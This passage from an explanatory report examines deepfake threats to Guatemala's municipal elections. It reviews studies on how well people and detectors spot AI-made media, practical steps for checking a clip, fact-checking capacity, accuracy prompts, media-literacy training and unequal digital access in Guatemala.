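Guatemala's 340 municipalities also give forgers many chances to change a result. If a fake had a 1% chance of deciding each mayoral race, a figure invented for illustration, and the races were independent, the chance that a fake would decide at least one race would be about 97%. A threat can therefore be small for any one candidate and still be likely to affect somebody.

Timing can make a weak fake more useful. The reputational damage that Hameleers and his colleagues measured had largely faded within a week, so a fake released a month before the vote may leave little trace. One released the night before can influence people while its effect is strongest and before fact-checkers respond. *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections* (Sorell, 2022) argues that a fake's success depends on good timing and on capturing enough of a distracted audience's attention. A forger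 who waits until the last hours therefore risks the fake not spreading far enough before the polls close.

A fake that supports a claim of fraud can still be useful after the vote. Someone could release a fake recording in which an election official seems to admit changing the results. Most voters would know little about the official, much as participants knew nothing about John Carter, so they would have few facts with which to judge the confession. Kapoor and Narayanan's argument about demand is a reason for concern, because many Guatemalans already distrust the tribunal and might welcome apparent proof.

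Such a recording could bring a losing candidate's supporters onto the streets or give a prosecutor a pretext to seize records, even if it didn't persuade the average voter, which is the effect most experiments try to measure. In 2023, Arévalo's opponents kept pressing their fraud claims for months without convincing evidence.

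## Whether spotting, checking and not sharing fakes works

Acción Ciudadana advises citizens to identify misleading content, verify it and avoid spreading it. If a fake can tip the result in a small municipality, this advice could matter even if it keeps only a few dozen voters from believing or forwarding the fake. Researchers have tested each habit, mostly outside Latin America, and the results differ a lot between habits.

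### How well people recognise AI-made media

In a typical test, people see or hear a mix of real and AI-made items and say which is which. Random guessing would get about half right.

People do little better than chance with still images. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) asked 165 people to sort deliberately difficult pictures, and they got 54% right. *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026) combined 36 studies with 13,197 participants and found a similar average accuracy of 56.1%. An older meta-analysis of 56 papers on all kinds of media, *As good as chance*, found 55.5% accuracy overall and 62% for audio, according to *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026).

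Results for video vary more. *Is this real?* (2026) lists earlier studies in which accuracy ranged from 58% to 89%, depending partly on how good the fakes were. In *DF26* (2026), Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues tested current fakes, using seven recent generators to make clips of a single person speaking to a camera, at a podium or in a studio. They showed five seconds of each clip, without sound, to an estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities. *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) tested 195 people on real and deepfake videos. Müller and Choong tested voices with an online game in which 1,768 people judged English recordings.

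| Study | Material | AI-made items recognised | Real items recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shykula and colleagues | Silent video | 52.6% | 76.0% |
| *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* | Deepfake video | 72% | 79% |
| Müller and Choong | English speech | 71.2% | 64.1% |

Sound may explain some of the difference between the two video studies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that fakes combining video, audio and text seem easier for people to detect.

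The students also judged fakes from two other collections, mostly face swaps and animated faces, and recognised 74.5% and 69.8% of them. Their accuracy on real clips hardly changed, so the drop to 52.6% came from better fakes. One generator made its clips by animating a single frame of a real video. Participants called 25.2% of these clips fake, but they also called 24.0% of the real clips fake, so they apparently couldn't tell the two apart.

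Listeners in the voice study recognised almost as many fakes as players of a similar game in 2021, who recognised 72.9%, but their accuracy on genuine recordings was lower, at 64.1% compared with 72.7%. Müller and Choong think people have become more suspicious of all recordings. The two games used different recordings, which could explain part of the change. Detection also varied by tool, and the listeners recognised only 61.3% of the fakes from commercial voice services.

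*A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes an experiment that tested whether voice clones can pass for the people they imitate, which also matters for candidates. Listeners took a clone and the real speaker for the same person about 80% of the time. They correctly judged whether a voice was AI-generated about 60% of the time.

People's confidence is also a poor guide to whether they have judged a video correctly. Participants in *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* were as confident in their judgments of deepfakes as of real videos, although they made more mistakes on the deepfakes.

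Practice helps a little. Players in the voice game got 67.0% right in their first five rounds, and those who had played more than 15 rounds got 71.0%. Accuracy levelled off after about 20 rounds. The game revealed the right answer every time, which does not happen on WhatsApp, and the better players may have been more likely to continue. In an earlier experiment, *Warning* (Mai, Bray and colleagues, 2023) found that hearing examples of deepfakes beforehand made almost no difference. Stockner and colleagues found an accuracy of 62.2% in experiments that tried to improve people's detection of fake faces, so a voter who had such training would still make a lot of mistakes.

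### Why odd hands and lips are no longer reliable signs

Advice on spotting deepfakes often lists flaws, many of which had specific technical causes. Early face-swap models learned from photographs in which people mostly had their eyes open, so the faces they made seldom blinked. The software also produced a small image of the face and stretched it to fit the head, which blurred the edges. Image generators drew extra fingers because hands take many positions and one part of a hand often covers another. Lip movements did not match the speech because separate programs made the sound and the picture.

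These causes have weakened as developers have used more varied training data and built models that produce a whole scene at once. According to *LITE* (2026), early detection software looked for odd blinking and warped faces, but as generators improved, researchers turned to models that learn less obvious traces from data. Shykula and colleagues' results suggest that people often can't see those traces, because the generator that fooled people most was one of the easier ones for several detectors to catch.

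A forger can also make ten versions of a clip and publish the one without visible errors, such as a sixth finger. Compression hides smaller errors. It also blurs faces in genuine videos, so a smeared mouth may only be the result of compression, or of a cheap phone in bad light.

Some fakes still look wrong. In the study by Shykula and colleagues, people recognised about three quarters of the clips from two of the generators as fake. An obvious flaw is therefore still a good reason to check a clip, but a clip without obvious flaws may still be fake.

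### Why most alarms would be false

Laboratory tests usually contain a far higher share of fakes than a voter is likely to see, which makes people's suspicions look more useful than they are. Suppose a voter sees 1,000 political clips during the campaign, 20 of them fake. The voter flags 60% of the fakes (12 clips), missing the other eight, and also flags 40% of the 980 real clips (392). Only about 3% of the 404 flagged clips are fake.

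The voter's judgement has added very little, because a clip picked at random already had a 2% chance of being fake. There are so many real clips that even a modest rate of false alarms means hundreds of them are wrongly flagged. If half of the 1,000 clips were fake, as in many experiments, the same voter would flag 300 fakes and 200 real clips, so 60% of the flagged clips would be fake.

Even a better judge, who caught 90% of the 20 fakes and wrongly flagged just 10% of the real clips, would mostly flag real ones. Of the 116 clips flagged, only 18 (about 16%) would be fake.

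The share of Guatemalan political clips that are fake is unknown, and it will vary by source. A recording that a new anonymous account posts two nights before the vote is more likely to be fake than a clip from a televised debate. A voter can therefore learn more from checking where a clip came from than from examining it closely.

### How detectors work and where they fail

Detection software could in theory spot fakes better than the human eye. Developers usually build it by training a neural network on many real and AI-made examples to find patterns that separate them, such as faint regularities in texture or in how pixels change between frames. The network then scores each new clip, and someone has to choose the score above which a clip counts as fake. Raising that threshold reduces false alarms but lets more fakes through.

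Researchers often measure detectors by AUROC, or AUC, which is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen real item. It does not depend on the threshold used to label an item fake. A perfect detector gets 100%, and random guessing gets 50%.

Shykula and colleagues tested nine detectors, all trained on a well-known collection of older fakes. The detectors scored between 75.6 and 94.3 on a benchmark of face swaps and talking faces, but between 44.0 and 69.7 on the new clips. One detector scored 13.6 on clips from a commercial generator, Grok Imagine, meaning it usually rated the fakes as more genuine than the real videos.

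Newer training data can help. When Shykula and colleagues retrained the best detector on clips from one recent generator, its average score rose from 76.0 to 82.3, and it scored above 93 on three of the four commercial tools. Retraining it on clips from a different generator lowered the average to 72.3. A detector trained on this year's fakes may therefore not recognise next year's.

Tests on material from social media give similar results. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) collected fakes that people had encountered online in 2024, in 52 languages. The AUC of leading open-source detectors was 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on earlier benchmarks. Commercial detectors did better but were less accurate than human forensic analysts. No commercial detector reached 90% accuracy, according to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026).

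*Bridging the Gap* (2025) explains that social networks often shrink and heavily compress files to save bandwidth and storage, which can remove the fine detail that detectors need. In *SynthForensics* (2026), heavy compression cut the scores of the best face-based detectors by 25 to 40 points on one set of videos. *Celeb-DF++* (2025) found an average loss of only 7.5% for whole videos under its strongest compression. The damage evidently depends on the detector and the material, so a score for the original file may not hold for a copy recorded from a screen.

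#### Spanish and Mayan languages

Language also affects how well detectors work, though less predictably. *FairTalking-Bench* (2026) reports that four video detectors trained on English clips lost about 10% to 13% of their performance on Spanish ones. But *BabelFake* (2026), which compared English, German, Italian, French and Spanish, found that the hardest language varied with the detector and its training data. Developers can address part of this problem, and *HISPASpoof* (2025) offers a dataset for the forensic study of Spanish speech.

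There is much less evidence for Mayan languages. *AT-ADD* (2026), a competition for audio detectors, grouped 58 languages by how much training material the organisers had released. The top five systems averaged 86.8% on a combined accuracy measure for the languages with the most material and 81.7% for those with the least. *SpeechFake* (2025) also found that detectors trained only on English and Chinese did worse on other languages, but the drop was smaller for a model first trained on speech in many languages. These moderate losses give some hope that detectors could work on K'iche' or Q'eqchi'. But neither finding comes from a test on a Mayan language, so a detector's output on a K'iche' voice note is not proof.

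Even a good detector would produce many false alarms if voters ran every clip through it. It is more useful to a fact-checker who already has reasons to doubt a recording and can compare the detector's score with that evidence.

### Checking one clip step by step

Verifying a clip starts with its history. Suppose a voter receives a WhatsApp video in which a candidate for mayor seems to promise a road contract to a donor. The video carries the logo of a local news page the voter doesn't know.

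1. **Find the first source.** The voter asks the sender where the clip came from, then looks for the oldest public copy and a longer version. The full speech may show that someone cut a sentence or replaced the sound. WhatsApp labels messages that people have forwarded many times, but the label does not reveal who posted them first.
2. **Search by image.** The voter takes screenshots of several frames and uploads them to a search engine that looks for matching pictures. If the forger altered existing footage, the search may find the original, which is how fact-checkers exposed the fake of Sergio Massa in Argentina. A fully generated scene has no original, so an empty result does not make the clip genuine.
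3. **Read laterally.** Lateral reading means leaving a page to see what other sources say about it and its author. The voter searches for the name of the news page and checks who runs it, how old it is and whether other outlets report the same promise. A search of this kind might have raised doubts about El Heraldo, the Facebook page with a newspaper-like name that attacked Semilla in 2023.
4. **Look for provenance data.** Some cameras, editing programs and AI tools attach a signed record of how they made or changed a file. Software can check whether anyone has altered the record, and some generators also add an invisible watermark.
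5. **Ask a fact-checker.** The voter searches for an existing article and, if there is none, sends in the clip with whatever the earlier steps turned up. The candidate's denial is worth reading but does not settle the matter, since a politician may also deny a genuine recording.

Provenance data can be strong evidence, because a valid record that names an AI tool shows how somebody made the picture. But many platforms discard these records when they process uploads, and screenshots and screen recordings don't keep them. Most genuine clips from ordinary phones have no record either, so a missing record means very little. A record also can't show that the caption is true.

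The whole check takes much longer than the seven seconds Pavão's participants spent on an average picture. Few people will do it for every clip, so it makes sense to save it for clips they would otherwise forward or let influence their vote.

### Whether checking improves people's judgement

Lateral reading is the best-tested of these steps. Sam Wineburg and colleagues at Stanford University adapted it from the habits of professional fact-checkers, who quickly leave an unfamiliar site to find out who is behind it. Their paper *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (2022) describes a trial in an American school district, where teachers gave 271 students six 50-minute lessons. These students improved significantly more at judging whether online material was credible than 228 similar students in ordinary classes.

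The trial took place in real classrooms, and students could use the open internet, so its result is more convincing than one from a quiz on invented headlines. But the students received about five hours of teaching, so a paragraph of advice in a newspaper will probably do much less. They also evaluated websites and posts, which at least have a name or an address to look up.

Simply telling people to search online can backfire. *Online Searches to Evaluate Misinformation Can Increase Its Perceived Veracity* (2024), by Kevin Aslett and colleagues, reports five experiments in which people judged recent news articles. In the first, participants encouraged to search online were 19% more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true than those who were not. The effect was concentrated among people whose searches returned low-quality sources.

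This can happen because a new falsehood often appears online before any correction. Someone who pastes its headline into a search engine may find only sites that repeat it, and the repetition looks like confirmation. Searching for the publisher's name instead of the claim partly avoids this problem.

A fake about a mayor in a small municipality would be particularly hard to check by searching, because there may be no reliable coverage to find and a net center can put the same false story on several pages in an afternoon. A voter who finds only copies should treat the clip as unverified and not count the copies as independent reports.

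### Who checks facts in Guatemala

The main Guatemalan fact-checkers in this account are Fáctica, a project of Agencia Ocote, and La Linterna, an alliance that Ocote coordinated during the 2023 election. Fáctica published 72 fact-checks in five months during the 2019 campaign, according to Poynter (2019). At that pace, about one every two days, it could not check even one claim from each of the 2027 mayoral races.

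Fáctica has since added other tools. In March 2025 Agencia Ocote introduced Fáctibot, which it calls the first chatbot against disinformation in Central America. A chatbot can make existing fact-checks easier to find, but a person still has to investigate a new clip from a small town. In March 2026 Agencia Ocote published a "prebunking" kit, which prepares people for misleading claims before they see them. The kit was for that year's *elecciones de segundo grado*, in which institutions choose senior officials without a popular vote.

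The project was still publishing in April 2026, when it rejected a claim by the attorney general, Consuelo Porras, that her office was efficient. The same month, its site carried an appeal from LatamChequea, a regional network of fact-checkers, to keep fact-checking going. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, had warned about Community Notes, a system in which users write the corrections, and the network supported those warnings.

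#### Why voice notes are hard to check

Voice notes in private groups give fact-checkers the least evidence. A voice note has no picture to search for and often no visible author, place or date. WhatsApp's encryption keeps outsiders from reading private chats, so someone in the group has to send the voice note to fact-checkers, who cannot search the platform for the first copy or see how far it has spread.

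The recording may not help a fact-checker much. A few seconds of compressed speech with traffic in the background contain less evidence than a long, clean file, and the noise could be real or added by a forger. The fact-checker can compare the voice with known recordings, but a good clone will sound similar. It is often more useful to find out, through local contacts and phone calls, whether the supposed speaker was somewhere else at the time, whether other people were in the room, and whether the details fit.

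By the time a fact-checker has an answer, the note may have spread through hundreds of groups that the fact-checker cannot reach. Members of those groups then have to post the correction themselves, and they may be reluctant to contradict a relative in front of the family.

### Prompts to think before sharing

People can avoid much of this work by not forwarding doubtful recordings. The simplest way to encourage this is an accuracy prompt, which asks people to consider whether something is true before they share it. The idea is that many people can recognise a doubtful story but share it anyway because they are thinking about whether it is funny or helps their side.

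Gordon Pennycook and David Rand combined the results of 20 experiments on 26,863 Americans in *Accuracy Prompts Are a Replicable and Generalizable Approach for Reducing the Spread of Misinformation* (2022). Prompting people to think about accuracy reduced their intention to share false headlines by 10% compared with the control groups and had little effect on their intention to share true ones. If 30 out of 100 people would have shared a false story, a reduction of that size would leave 27.

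That effect is small for one person, but it can grow each time a fake is forwarded. If everyone who received a fake were 10% less likely to pass it on, and all else stayed the same, about 41% fewer people would be receiving it after five rounds (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that everyone in the chain has seen a prompt and that each prompt still works.

Prompts have also worked outside the United States. In *Understanding and Combatting Misinformation Across 16 Countries on Six Continents* (2023), Antonio Arechar and colleagues tested them with 34,286 people in 16 countries, including Argentina, Brazil and Mexico. Both the prompts and short media-literacy tips generally improved the quality of the news people were willing to share. The headlines were about COVID-19, though, and people may be less careful with a story that hurts a candidate they dislike.

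Most of these studies measured what people said they would share during a single session. In a field experiment on Twitter, Pennycook and colleagues (2021) found that one message about accuracy improved the quality of the news sources that users shared over the following day. This is better evidence about real behaviour, but a day is much shorter than a campaign. Voters would probably need regular reminders, and some would learn to ignore them.

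People may also find it harder to resist sharing deepfakes than headlines. The survey of AI-generated voices cites a study in which people were more likely to share deepfake videos than audio fakes or cheap edits. An accuracy prompt can only help people who have some doubt about a recording, and a convincing fake may not raise any. Advice not to share anything from an unknown source would still work then, because voters can follow it without noticing the fake.

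Such a rule may also lead voters to hold back genuine recordings. A real video of a mayor buying votes often comes from an anonymous witness, who could send it to journalists or election observers. They can check it before they publish it.

### Media-literacy training

Training is meant to improve people's judgement before they see a particular story. *A Digital Media Literacy Intervention Increases Discernment Between Mainstream and False News in the United States and India* (2020), by Andrew Guess and colleagues, tested a short set of tips on spotting false news. The tips improved people's ability to tell mainstream from false headlines by 26.5% in a representative American sample and by 17.5% in an online sample of highly educated Indians. Some of the American gain remained several weeks later.

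The tips had no measurable effect in a largely rural part of northern India, where far fewer people used social media. In *Educative Interventions to Combat Misinformation* (2021), Sumitra Badrinathan also found no average improvement after trainers gave people in the Indian state of Bihar an hour-long lesson in person during the 2019 election. The lesson made supporters of the ruling party worse at recognising false stories that suited their side.

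A longer course in Bihar worked much better. *Countering Misinformation Early* (2025), by Priyadarshi Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues, tested a four-month course, mainly about health, among about 13,500 schoolchildren in 583 villages. Students became better at telling true information from false, including political claims the course had not covered, and the improvement was still present four months after the course ended. Their parents improved as well.

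The Indian results are more relevant to rural Guatemala than the American ones, although India differs greatly from Guatemala. They suggest that a workshop shortly before the election will achieve little, but that lessons in schools could help if they begin early enough. A course of the same length would have to start by about February 2027, because the vote is due in June.

*Deepfakes' Cognitive, Emotional, and Behavioral Impact* (Kang and Valadez, 2025) combined 24 experiments with 20,685 participants from ten countries. It gives some evidence that the effect of deepfakes on people's judgements of credibility and intention to share varies with their media literacy. But people with more media literacy also differ in other ways, such as education, so this does not show that a media literacy course would have the same effect.

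Training can also make people doubt true news. The tips that Guess and colleagues tested lowered belief in mainstream headlines, though less than in false ones. In *Prominent Misinformation Interventions Reduce Misperceptions but Increase Scepticism* (2024), Emma Hoes and colleagues tested media-literacy tips, fact-checks and news coverage of misinformation with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Each reduced belief in false claims but also made accurate information seem less credible.

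Accuracy prompts do less harm to belief in true news because they change what people share more than what they believe. Whether training does more good than harm depends on how many false stories people see. If nearly everything a voter sees is true, a small loss of belief in true news can outweigh a larger loss of belief in false news. Müller and Choong therefore recommend that media-literacy campaigns teach people about excessive suspicion as well as deepfakes.

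### Who can follow the advice in Guatemala

Most of these checks need a phone, an internet connection and some practice, and Guatemalans have unequal access to these. In the 2018 census, rural and Maya people had much less access to mobile phones than urban people and Ladinos. Erazo and Texaj report that 62% of Guatemalans used a smartphone, and that 66% of men and 58% of women had access to a mobile phone. Fewer than 30% of Guatemalans used the internet, a computer or a broadband service.

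Smartphones have since become much more common. *¿(Des)conectados?* (Ávalos, Fernández and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Inter-American Development Bank, used a survey of 2,040 Guatemalans from 2023 and 2024 and found that 81% had a smartphone. The gap between urban and rural people was no more than six percentage points, as was the gap between Indigenous people and everyone else. The two surveys did not ask exactly the same question, so the increase is approximate.

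The quality of the connection still differs a lot:

| Group | Wifi at home | Mobile internet | Computer at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban | 59% | 41% | 30% |
| Rural | 46% | 45% | 20% |
| Indigenous | 38% | 53% | 19% |
| Not Indigenous | 62% | 37% | 30% |

Indigenous people therefore rely more on mobile data, which can run out. Among people with primary education or less, 59% said they had run out of data at least once in the previous three months, compared with 17% of those with a university education. After running out, voters whose plans include free WhatsApp could still forward a deepfake but could not search for its source.

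Even these figures may be too favourable. In the official 2023 living-conditions survey, 2% of extremely poor households, 11% of other poor households and 30% of households that were not poor had home internet, according to the state news agency (AGN, 2024). In the development bank's survey, 54% of all respondents had home wifi. The two surveys may have counted shared connections differently, but the gap is so large that the true national level is uncertain.

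Fewer people have digital skills than have phones. Ávalos and colleagues asked recent internet users whether they could do seven basic digital tasks on their own, including choosing search terms and telling true from false information online. Only 12% felt confident about all seven, compared with 23% across the 11 countries in the wider study. Among people with primary education or less, 29% felt confident about none. Confidence is a poor measure of skill, as the deepfake tests show, but someone who does not know how to choose search terms is unlikely to trace a video to its source.

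Illiteracy is another barrier. In the 2018 census, 18.5% of people aged seven or older could not read and write (21.7% among women and 15.0% among men), according to *Infografias resultados del censo 2018*. A written fact-check in Spanish cannot directly help many of these people, or anyone who understands only a Mayan language. A spoken correction in the listener's own language, short enough to send as a voice note, could reach them in the same groups where the fake is circulating. Almost everyone can decline to forward a doubtful clip, because that requires no data, search skills or reading.
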